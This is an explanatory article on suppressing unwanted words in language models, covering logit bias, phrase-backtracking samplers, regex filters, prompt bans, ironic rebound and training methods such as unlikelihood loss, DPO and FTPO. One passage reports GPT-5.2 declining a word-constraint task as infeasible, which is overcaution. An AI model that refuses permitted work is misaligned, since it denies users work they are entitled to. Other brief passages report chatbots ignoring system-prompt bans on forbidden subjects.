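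Jon and colleagues measured the trade-off with a filter that discards any candidate translation containing a banned item. They ran the filter at its strictest setting on 50 news sentences. One version discarded a translation only if it contained all the tokens of a banned word in order, and the other discarded it if it contained any of them. COMET is an automatic score of translation quality, where higher is better.

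| What the filter blocks | Banned words that still appeared | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.599 |
| Whole banned words | 5% | 0.577 |
| Every token of a banned word | 3% | 0.476 |

Blocking every token caught another 2% of the banned words, but quality fell more than five times as much. The words that still appeared were probably capitalized differently or split into tokens differently, because the count ignored capitalization while the filter matched exact tokens.

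Even a list that covers only the intended words will sometimes block the best word for a sentence. *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash edited eight AI-written articles twice, once normally and once with a bias of −8 on words typical of AI prose. The original articles contained 264 of these words, and the versions edited with the bias contained 180. The bias probably caused most of the drop, because the normal edits barely changed the articles.

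In one article, the bias removed "appears", which turned a cautious observation into an assertion. In another, "That detail matters because" became "That details why". Six of the eight biased versions kept the meaning and read at least as well as the original, compared with seven of the eight normal edits. A stronger bias of −100 eliminated the listed words, but the model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

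### Which models still accept a logit bias

Several of the models in these examples are no longer available or soon won't be. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives a shutdown date of 17 February 2026 for the version of GPT-4o in the em-dash script and 23 October 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also says that newer models, especially reasoning models, may not support every setting. Microsoft lists logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models on its service.

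The developer who ran the DeepSeek test also sent requests with a logit bias to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the three versions of GPT-5.6, and all nine returned an error. These tests date from July 2026 and do not cover the GPT-6 models that OpenAI's reference page now lists. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models has no logit bias setting.

Open models and some older commercial ones still accept a bias. On 29 July 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on many companies' servers, listed 115 models as supporting it, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3. But *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* reports that one server for a Qwen model advertised the setting but rejected every request that used it. A server for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, accepted a bias of −100 and ignored it, so the banned word could still appear with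 no error message.

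## Filters that block whole phrases

A token mask acts before a word is finished, so a ban on "catatonic" can also block other words that start with the token "cat". A phrase filter checks the text against the banlist after the model has finished the word or phrase, and makes the model write the passage again only if there is a match.

### The Antislop sampler

The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues is a backtracking sampler, which returns to the start of a banned phrase and chooses again.

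1. The sampler generates text in the usual way and stores the model's probabilities for each position.
2. After each new token, it searches the text for the words, phrases and patterns on the banlist.
3. When it finds a complete match, it returns to the token where the match begins and discards the text from there on.
4. It multiplies the probability of that token by 10^(−10s), where s is a ban strength between 0 and 1 that the user sets.
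5. It removes unlikely candidates with a rule called min-p and draws a token from the rest.
6. If it draws the same token again, it lets the phrase stand and ignores that match in later searches.

Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With min-p at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.06 when the most likely token has a probability of 0.60, and 0.005 when it has a probability of 0.05. The rule matters here because lowering the most likely token's probability raises the probability of every other token, including those that make no sense in the sentence.

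Suppose a model writes "Her voice was barely above a whisper", a common cliché in machine-written fiction. The sampler detects the banned phrase only at "whisper", then returns to "voice" and penalizes it. The penalty has the same effect as a logit bias of about −23s on "voice", but only at that position. It also discourages harmless continuations such as "Her voice was steady", though "voice" remains available in the next sentence.

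The sampler keeps "Her" and everything before it, so the story still leads up to the cliché. A mask has the same weakness, as the "delve" example showed. Melcer and colleagues' method, AprAD, can go back further.

Searching the text avoids some problems with token bans. In Paech and colleagues' published settings, the search for banned words ignores capitals and matches only whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't block "cation". If the model spells a banned word with unusual tokens, the finished word still matches. For pairs and triples of words, the search skips short function words, so "voice barely whisper" covers both "voice barely above a whisper" and "voice was barely a whisper". Other inflections and translations of a banned word still get through unless someone lists them.

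### Soft bans

At a ban strength of 1, the sampler divides the token's probability by ten billion, which amounts to a hard ban. Lower values give what Paech and colleagues call a soft ban, which allows the phrase when the model has no good alternative.

Their example is a request for an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the banlist, a ban strength of 0.2 and min-p at 0.1. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", and min-p removes any candidate less than 10% as likely as the top one, so the sampler picks "Tapestry" anyway.

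The same steps at higher strengths show how quickly a soft ban becomes a hard one. The table counts only these two words.

| Ban strength | "Tapestry" after the penalty | Words that pass min-p | Chance that "Tapestry" stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | Tapestry | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | Tapestry, Mural | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | Tapestry, Mural | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | Mural | 0% |

The min-p setting matters as much as the ban strength. At the published setting of 0.01, "Mural" would pass the min-p filter even at a ban strength of 0.2, although the sampler would still choose "Tapestry" in about 95% of the draws that produce either word.

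To test soft bans, Paech and colleagues compared ordinary writing prompts with prompts that asked for a 500-word story containing a banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary writing and fully allowed them when the prompt asked for them. The result for requested phrases is more permissive than the table suggests. A model copying a phrase from its instructions probably gives the next word a probability above 0.99, and it can also generate the phrase later in the story if an earlier attempt is blocked.

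### Comparison with token bans

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues drew up the lists by comparing the model's stories with human writing and taking the most overused items. The published settings for the list of 2,000 specify 1,000 single words, 500 pairs and 500 triples. For each method and list size, the model wrote 1,000 stories from prompts collected on Reddit. GPT-5 scored the stories for spelling and grammar, formatting errors, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality.

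The sampler removed every banned pattern at all three list sizes, and its stories scored slightly higher than those written without any ban, which scored 67.8 out of 100. Token bans gave the first token of each pattern a logit bias of −100. Paech and colleagues judged that these bans made the model unusable at 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 its stories scored 28.

Multi-word phrases help explain the collapse. Gemma's most overused three-word combinations include "heart hammered ribs", "said voice devoid" and "felt profound sense". Blocking these by their first tokens also blocks the words "heart", "said" and "felt", which a story can hardly do without. Sukino, who maintains a phrase banlist for users of the chat program SillyTavern, warns that the list will "break the model" on services that can ban only single tokens.

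The finding that the sampler does not reduce quality is less well supported. No human rated the stories, and Paech and colleagues call for human ratings. GPT-5 also scored each story separately, so the scores would not reflect a replacement name that recurred across all 1,000 stories.

The sampler's clearest drawback is that it slows generation. Each time it finds a match, it discards text the model has already generated, and with a long list this can happen hundreds of times in one answer. On a single Nvidia H100 processor, throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 25 times as long with the longer list. Part of the slowdown occurs because the software generates text in chunks and searches only at the end of each one. Paech and colleagues regard these figures as a worst case, because few users need such long lists. They also use the sampler's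 output to train a model that avoids the patterns without a filter.

### Sentence patterns

Some habits of language models are sentence structures with no fixed wording, such as "It's not a course, it's a journey". A list of phrases can't cover every version, but a regular expression can, because it is a search pattern with open slots, such as "not", then up to 100 characters, then "but". Paech and colleagues wrote five of these for the "not X, but Y" family and had the sampler go back to the start of each match. In Qwen3 4B, a small open model that overused the construction, its rate fell to 0.00 per thousand characters. That result was almost guaranteed if they measured the rate with the same expressions they banned.

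The published expressions also match text that contains no contrast. One of them matches "not" followed by a short stretch of text, the end of a sentence, and "it was". If it ignores capitalization, it matches "She did not answer. It was late."

False matches of this kind are common in human prose. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tested a detector for the same family of sentences on 206 hand-labelled passages of Italian. In text by language models, 82% of its matches were real examples, compared with only 17% in human text, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary negation. The detector also missed about half of the real examples. These figures are rough because the two annotators often disagreed about what counted as a real example.

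Even a filter that matched a construction perfectly would still remove useful sentences. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate of human writers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 307 of the models' uses by whether the context gave a reason to reject X, and the researchers audited its labels. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success, but unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU. By this test, 45.9% of the uses were useful, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, and 1.3% were faulty.

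### The same contrast in other words

All five banned expressions begin with a negation and end with the claim that replaces it. A model can make the same contrast in the opposite order, changing "It's not a greeting, it's a warning" to "It's a warning, not a greeting" or "It's a warning rather than a greeting". Neither of these sentences matches on its own. The model can also drop the negation and write "It's a warning", which is presumably what most people who ban the pattern want.

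Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, treat "rather than", "instead of", "as opposed to", "X, not Y" and "not X but Y" as forms of one rhetorical move. They found "rather than" 0.13 times per thousand words in language technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, many of them probably written with a language model's help. They conjecture that correcting one phrase would only lead models to make the same move with another. None of their data comes from a model banned from using a phrase, but their figures show that at least one of the alternatives is already a habit.

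Counting the other forms before and after a ban on "not X, but Y" would test this conjecture. "Rather than" is easy to count, since all ten matches that Zamaraeva and colleagues checked by hand were real contrasts. "X, not Y" is harder, because only 75% of the matches they checked in the 2026 papers and 35% in the 2019 papers were real, so an automatic count could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to substitution. The published result for Qwen3 4B covers only the family that the filter blocked, so it doesn't show whether the contrasts disappeared or changed form.

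Another approach is to filter whole drafts. Boggia had a model write six drafts for each Italian prompt and kept the one with the fewest "not X, but Y" constructions. Their density fell from 59.9 to 20.9 per ten thousand words. Having the model rewrite a draft without the construction brought it to zero. Choosing among complete drafts keeps the model's own phrasing and doesn't force a new choice mid-sentence. However, Boggia used only six prompts and did not count other forms of the contrast.

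### New favourites after a ban

Blocking a model's most overused phrases can make other phrases overused. The software that Paech and colleagues built around the sampler first generates stories without a ban and draws up a banlist from them. It then generates stories from the same prompts with the ban in force and analyses them again. According to a comment in the settings file, further rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", where "slop" means overused patterns.

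Paech writes in *Auto-Antislop*, the software's documentation, that each round saves a list of the patterns it added. These lists could show which phrases replaced the blocked ones, but the published settings for 2,000 patterns add no patterns after the first list. The paper's measures of suppression, quality and vocabulary don't identify the replacements either.

The sampler records its alternatives each time it goes back. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess" and the rejected name is "Elara". The alternatives that pass min-p are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". As with a mask, the result depends on the probabilities the model gave them before the ban. If "Elara" had 60% and "Nadia" 30%, a hard ban would give "Nadia" 75%, so most of the stories would use that name instead. If the remaining 40% were spread evenly over twenty names, each would get 5% after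 the ban.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured what replaces banned names, although they put the ban in the prompt and used no decoding filter. They had 20 models write short stories in English, Spanish, French and German. In one condition, the prompt listed the 20 names that the model used most often and told it to avoid them. They measured repetition by the probability that two characters, drawn at random from all of a model's stories, have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, this is

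SR = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The sum splits into two parts, one for names that made up at least 2% of the model's characters before the ban and one for all other names. A ban that works removes the first part without increasing the second.

| Average over 19 models | Already common names | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.070 | about 0.003 | 0.073 |
| 20 names banned in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

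After the ban, repetition of the other names rose about fivefold. Gemma 3 27B's most common name changed from "Tiber" to "Hemlock", Ministral 3 14B's from "Elias" to "Veyra", and Qwen 3.6 35B's from "Elara" to "Zog". The increase offset about a sixth of the repetition that the ban had removed, and total repetition fell by almost four-fifths. The most common name's share of characters also fell, from more than a fifth to 8%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report these averages, which don't support their statement that the new names concentrate as heavily as the old ones.

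The ban backfired in one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which normally gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. With the list of banned names in its prompt, it named far more characters, including 78 called "Zorvath" and 73 called "Zephyrine", and its repetition score rose from 0.028 to 0.081. A decoding filter would probably not have this effect, because it adds nothing to the prompt and acts only when a banned name appears.

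The new names were also less realistic. The share of characters whose first name appears in official records of real names fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in the English stories and from 42.7% to 8.7% in the German ones. It is unclear whether a decoding filter would also produce so many invented names. Its replacements come only from names that were already likely at that point, and in the "Princess" example most of these are ordinary.

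Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested a filter that adapts as new names become common. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names, each with a stated probability. A program counts how often each name has occurred in the model's earlier stories and in the current run. Among the sets in which every name is below 2%, it picks the one the model rated most probable. Average repetition fell to 0.004, and none of the formerly common names were repeated.

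Most of this improvement came from asking for several sets of names, which alone reduced repetition to 0.008. But without the counts, a model could keep overusing the same names. In Qwen 3.5 9B, "Elara" remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, given to 9% to 12% of characters. With the counts, "Elara" soon stopped being the most common name, and "Kaelen" led with 4% to 6% of characters.

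The share of real names in the English stories was 43.7%, much closer to normal than with the ban in the prompt. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. In a small blind test, three readers, one of whom was a study author, judged the names more natural than the unrestricted model's in six of the eight comparisons that produced a winner, a result that could be due to chance.

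Character names suit this method because a program can replace one without rewriting the sentence around it. Other overused words may be harder to replace this way. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would lead models to overuse "glimmer" instead, but they did not test this.

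## Instructions not to use a word

A token mask or a phrase filter acts after the model has scored the possible next tokens. An instruction such as "Do not use the word 'delve'" is part of the prompt, so it can affect the answer from the first word.

The model can attend to the instruction at every later step, so the instruction can change the score of any token in the vocabulary. In the earlier "delve" example, half of the answers still opened with "Let's", which usually leads to "delve", when the word was masked. An instruction can make that opening less likely, and the model can then write a sentence that doesn't need the banned word.

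A reasoning model can also work out such a sentence before it answers. In the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 97.4% of descriptions with reasoning and 72.2% without it.

An instruction does not guarantee that a model will avoid a word, because the decoder can still choose the banned token. The instruction also usually puts the word into the context, where the model can copy it. Sometimes a model breaks the rule by mentioning it, as when a reply opens by promising not to say "goblin". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorts 5,267 failures by 15 models that had to write without a given letter. GPT-5.2 accounted for 493 of them, and in 443 it declined the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 restated the rule, including the forbidden letter, in 46 of its 146 failures.

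### The pink elephant problem

People who are told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) calls a similar failure in chatbots the "pink elephant problem". A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, forbids one subject and names another to discuss instead. In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities must not bring up American ones.

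To test this, they used a language model to write conversations that lead up to the forbidden subject, and had each chatbot write the last reply. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the subject, directly or indirectly. On a sample of 200 replies, its judgments matched one researcher's 98.5% of the time and another's 94.5% of the time.

| Model | Mentions with no rule | Mentions with the rule |
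|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |

The rule had no useful effect on the two original OpenHermes models, open chat models built on Llama 2. When a user asked directly about the forbidden subject, the models often answered, and sometimes then apologized and explained that they were not allowed to discuss it. The increase from 33% to 36% in the smaller model is weak evidence that the rule backfired, since the stated uncertainty on the difference is 1.3 points.

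To train a model to avoid a forbidden subject, Castricato and colleagues used a method called Direct Principle Feedback. They built a set of 162,000 conversations around pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. In each conversation, a language model wrote a final reply that mentioned the forbidden subject, then criticized that reply and rewrote it without the subject. The researchers then trained OpenHermes on both versions with direct preference optimization, which makes the rewritten reply more likely relative to the original.

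The training roughly halved how often the models mentioned a subject they had been told to avoid, bringing the rate close to GPT-4's. The test used pairs of subjects that did not appear in training, so the models had learned to obey a rule about a new subject. Without a rule, they mentioned the subject as often as before, and their scores on general tests barely changed. About one reply in six still broke the rule, but the conversations were designed to provoke a mention, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

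### When a ban makes the word more likely

Psychologists call it "ironic rebound" when trying to suppress a thought makes it come to mind more easily. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts introduces a topic, forbids a word and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the forbidden word, without having it write an answer.

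Their main score compares this probability with its level after the longest stretches of text:

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(forbidden word | ℓ) − μ

Here ℓ is the length of the intervening text, ranked from 0 to 1 within each model, and μ is the average log-probability in the longest 5% of cases. A score of 1 means the word is twice as likely as it is after a long text. The score was positive soon after the instruction in most models. It was highest when the intervening text was related to the topic and lowest when the text repeated what surrounded it. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

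These results don't show that the words "do not" caused the increase. A model may be more likely to repeat any word it has just read, and this score would count that as rebound. Separating the two effects would require a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Mann and colleagues compared their prompts with versions that left out the instruction, but those versions didn't mention the word either.

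*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested whether telling a model not to use a word changes what it writes. The experiment used 2,500 questions, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as "Spill the ___". Rana kept a question only if another language model gave the intended answer without seeing it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question 16 times with an instruction not to use the intended word.

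Rana calls the word's probability without the ban its semantic pressure, P₀. When this was below 0.2, 5% of answers broke the ban. The figure was 21% for pressures between 0.4 and 0.6, and 44% for pressures of 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This gives about 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. Individual questions varied widely around the curve.

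With greedy decoding, the model broke the ban on 624 of the 2,500 questions. Only 27% of these failures were rebounds, in which the ban had raised the word's probability. The ban had also raised it in 13% of the successes. In another 40% of the failures, the ban had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, and in the remaining 33% it had made little difference. Rebounds were typical only of failures at low pressure, which were rare. The model failed on 62 of the 1,004 questions with a pressure below 0.2, and in those failures the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

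The main advantage of an instruction is that the model can rephrase a sentence to avoid the banned word, but the questions demanded a one-word answer. A ban on "delve" in an essay should be much easier to follow. Still, the results suggest that an instruction is least reliable where only one word fits, which is also where a mask does the most damage.

### What happens inside the model

Rana traced the difference between success and failure to the last six of the model's 28 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. For words with a pressure of 0.8 or more, the last feed-forward network added 12.4 to the banned word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Both parts therefore left the word's logit higher when the ban failed, and the feed-forward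 network made the larger difference.

To test whether these layers cause the outcome, Rana replaced their activations, one layer at a time, with those from a run without the ban. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 where the ban had worked but lowered it by up to 0.15 where the ban had failed, which means that the ban had made the word more likely in those cases. Replacing activations in the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

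Mann and colleagues instead attribute rebound to attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. They disabled heads one by one and found that 15 to 20 of them, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the studies used different models and measured different things. Rana also tested a simpler explanation, that bans fail because the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The forbidden word did get more attention in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't explain why bans fail.

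Even when a model obeys a ban, the banned concept remains detectable in its activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the activations whether a concept is present. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.16 when the prompt did not mention the concept, 0.79 when it banned the concept and 0.76 when it asked for it. These scores come from the first layer, where the gap was largest, and are averaged over many token positions. The presence of the banned word in the prompt probably explains part of them.

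In general, though, asking for a concept left a stronger trace than banning it, so Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find rebound in this stronger sense. They also found that the banned concept never appeared in the output, but this may be partly because they excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analyses of banned prompts.

### Telling a model not to use em dashes

In November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now obeyed users who told it not to use em dashes. The base instructions for Codex also contain a rule against em dashes.

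Freeburg measured how well such a rule works. Four models wrote essays with no rule, with a rule against markdown formatting, and with the markdown rule plus "Do not use em dashes." The table gives the number of em dashes per thousand words.

| Rule in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
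| No markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used nearly four per thousand words, slightly more than the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by human writers. The rate under the ban was higher in longer essays, at 6.97 when Freeburg asked for 5,000 words.

GPT-5.4's result is consistent with OpenAI's statement, but the model already used few em dashes, so the ban could only reduce their number slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence that a model can follow the rule, since it normally used about as many em dashes as DeepSeek V3. Claude almost stopped using them when told only to avoid markdown.

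Freeburg did not measure what replaced the dashes. The ban and the markdown rule together removed between seven and nine dashes per thousand words from the essays of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models must have used other punctuation or written different sentences. The count covered only the em dash character, so an essay that used en dashes or double hyphens instead would have counted as obeying the ban. Freeburg checked for those substitutes in the Llama models, which used no em dashes even without a rule, but reports no such check for the four models that received the ban.

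### Three ways to word the rule

A rule can name the banned word ("Do not use the word 'goblin'"), name a category that includes it ("Do not mention mythical creatures"), or specify what to write instead ("Describe software faults in plain technical terms"). The Codex rule on goblins combines a list of words with a category. None of the experiments described here compares all three wordings for the same banned word.

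Naming the word is the most thoroughly tested of the three. Its drawback, which Rana identified, is that mentioning the word can make the model more likely to use it. The model can also still use near equivalents such as "gremlin". Longer lists of words can cause problems too. Llama 3.3 70B began naming characters "Zorvath" after its prompt listed 20 names to avoid.

Rana recommends naming a category instead of the word, as in "Do not mention any cities" rather than "Do not say Paris". Rana also suggests hinting at the word, as in "Avoid the word that rhymes with 'ferris'", but tested neither approach.

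Ramnauth and Scassellati ran the closest test of a rule that doesn't name the word. They compared "Do not mention white bear" with a ban on mentioning or alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The banned concept was less detectable in the model's activations with the description (a probe score of 0.66) than with the name (0.79). But with both wordings, the output was slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than with no ban, and by the same amount. Avoiding the name may therefore make little practical difference when the model is already following the rule. The experiment doesn't show whether it helps on prompts where the model would otherwise break the rule, which is where Rana expects it to help.

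Freeburg's markdown rule also works somewhat like a rule about a category, if the em dash is part of the same habit as headings and lists. It nearly eliminated em dashes in Claude Opus 4.6 but reduced them by only 29% in GPT-4.1, so how much a broad rule covers seems to depend on the model.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a Japanese chat companion called Lita, whose developers first gave it a one-line instruction, "do not become poem-like". The first author still saw too much poetic language in pilot tests, so the developers added a list of banned expressions with worked examples, which they later revised. This was one deployment of one model, and the developers did not compare the two rules under controlled conditions.

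People often advise telling the model what to write instead, but there is less direct evidence that this works. Every rule that Castricato and colleagues tested named a preferred subject, and the original OpenHermes models still did not follow them. Naming an alternative therefore does not guarantee success. It might have helped the other models, but finding out would require repeating the test without the preferred subject.

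*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of coding rules that matched their usual way of writing a program. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against their usual way. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a prohibition requires the model to suppress its default. It also proposes replacing "do not use Y, use Z instead" with explicit steps for producing Z, but does not test this.

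A prohibition can also be harder for models to follow than a positive instruction that asks for the same result. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) told models to answer short questions in a fixed number of words and varied only the wording of the instruction. Across 11 models, 49.5% of answers had the right length after "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% after "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% after "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

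Negation was only part of the reason. In a follow-up with nine models, the original positive instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, but a positive instruction with the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", succeeded only 36.7% of the time, close to the 33.8% for the "Avoid" version. In the first test, the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive form, succeeding 50.1% of the time. Keeping the instruction short and stating the desired result early may therefore matter as much as avoiding "do not".

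These tests concern word counts, where the positive and negative instructions require the same thing. A ban on a word has no exact positive counterpart, because "write 'bug'" is a narrower rule than "do not write 'goblin'". The best wording may also differ between models. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the positive instruction most reliably of the 11 models, but ranked fifth when the rule was "Use no word count except N".

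## Training a word out of a model

Training changes a model's weights, so it can make a word less likely in every later conversation, even with no instruction in the prompt and no mask applied during decoding. Which words replace it depends on how the training treats the alternatives.

### Penalizing a word

In ordinary training, a language model reads text and learns to give a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for words that should not come next. With one unwanted token c, the loss at each step is

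L = −log p(x) − α·log(1 − p(c))

where x is the token that comes next in the training text and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. With α at 1, the penalty is 2.3 if the model gives c a probability of 0.9 and only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01, so it acts mainly on words that the model was about to write.

Welleck and colleagues designed the method to stop models from repeating themselves. In one example, a model trained on Wikipedia articles began listing the languages in a song, then wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. The method penalized tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, which reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 28%. A second round of training, which penalized repeats in the model's own output, reduced it to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text.

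The penalty lowers the unwanted token's probability without specifying which tokens should replace it. In the earlier example, the model gave "delve" a probability of 0.50, "dig" 0.20 and "look" 0.10. According to the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive, the penalty on "delve" raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so "dig" gets twice the push that "look" does. A mask would keep "dig" exactly twice as likely as "look", but repeated training with the penalty alone would widen the gap in favour of "dig". The first term of the loss can counteract this, because it raises the probability of whichever word the training text contains.

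Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the penalty to every word that a chat model overuses. They multiplied each word's penalty by

β(c) = p_model(c) · log(p_model(c) / p_human(c))

where the two probabilities are the word's share of the model's output and of human text. Words that the model uses no more often than people do get no penalty. Because the training keeps updating p_model from the model's recent output, a substitute that became overused would start to attract a penalty too. A fixed banlist can't adapt in this way.

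In Li and colleagues' test on casual conversation, the share of very common words fell by 9 percentage points, to the human level, and the share of rare words rose by 3 points. The test grouped words only by frequency, so the result doesn't show whether the rarer words were near equivalents of the common ones. The model was also much smaller than current chat models.

### Pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Castricato and colleagues used to teach OpenHermes to avoid forbidden subjects, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l as

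L = −log σ(β·[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

where p₀ is the probability before this training and β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and the push is stronger for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

To remove a word, a developer can train the model to prefer an answer without it to a paired answer that contains it. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, this gives the model a replacement to learn. However, the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can shrink even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair.

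Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small open models on a single prompt with one-word answers and recorded which words gained probability. The probabilities below show the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
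| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and both forms with a leading space |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes", "yes" |

In the first case, the model just switched to other spellings of the answer it was supposed to prefer. In the last case, training the model to say "No" made it more likely to say "Yes".

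Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors that a model stores for its output tokens. A token's logit measures how well the model's current activations line up with that token's vector, and training on a pair moves the activations along the difference between the two vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so their vectors have a large part in common. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels that part, and what remains can point toward "Yes". By the same reasoning, training a model to prefer "gremlin" to "goblin" would do little to steer it away from creatures, since both words refer to creatures.

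The effect also appeared in a more realistic setting, when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They largely prevented the drop by removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations in the model.

### Training in the substitutes

Paech and colleagues designed final token preference optimization (FTPO) to remove overused words with less damage than DPO. It trains on the alternatives that the Antislop sampler records. In one example, which begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

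FTPO explicitly trains the model to use substitutes, and makes several of them more likely at once. The published settings discard any example with fewer than four alternatives. They also reduce how often the most common tokens appear in the data, so that a few common patterns don't dominate the training.

The loss has three terms. The first makes each chosen token overtake the rejected one:

L₁ = Σ w_c·log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

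Here Δ_c is the logit of chosen token c minus the logit of the rejected token, and m is the margin by which the chosen token should lead, set to 2 by default. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. It is 1 when "Nadia" is behind or level with "Elara", 0.5 when "Nadia" leads by one logit, and 0 when it leads by two or more.

A lead of two logits makes one token about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as another. If all four names led "Elara" by exactly that much and no other name were possible, each would have a probability of 24% and "Elara" would have 3%. This training could spread the stories over more names than a mask would, because a name drops out of the first term when it reaches the margin, while names still below the margin continue to rise. Under a mask, a strong second most likely name keeps its lead over the rest.

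The second term holds the chosen and rejected logits, which Paech and colleagues call the targets, near their original values:

L₂ = average over targets of max(|y − y₀| − 0.5, 0)²

where y is the current logit and y₀ the logit before training. A target can move by half a logit in either direction at no cost. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

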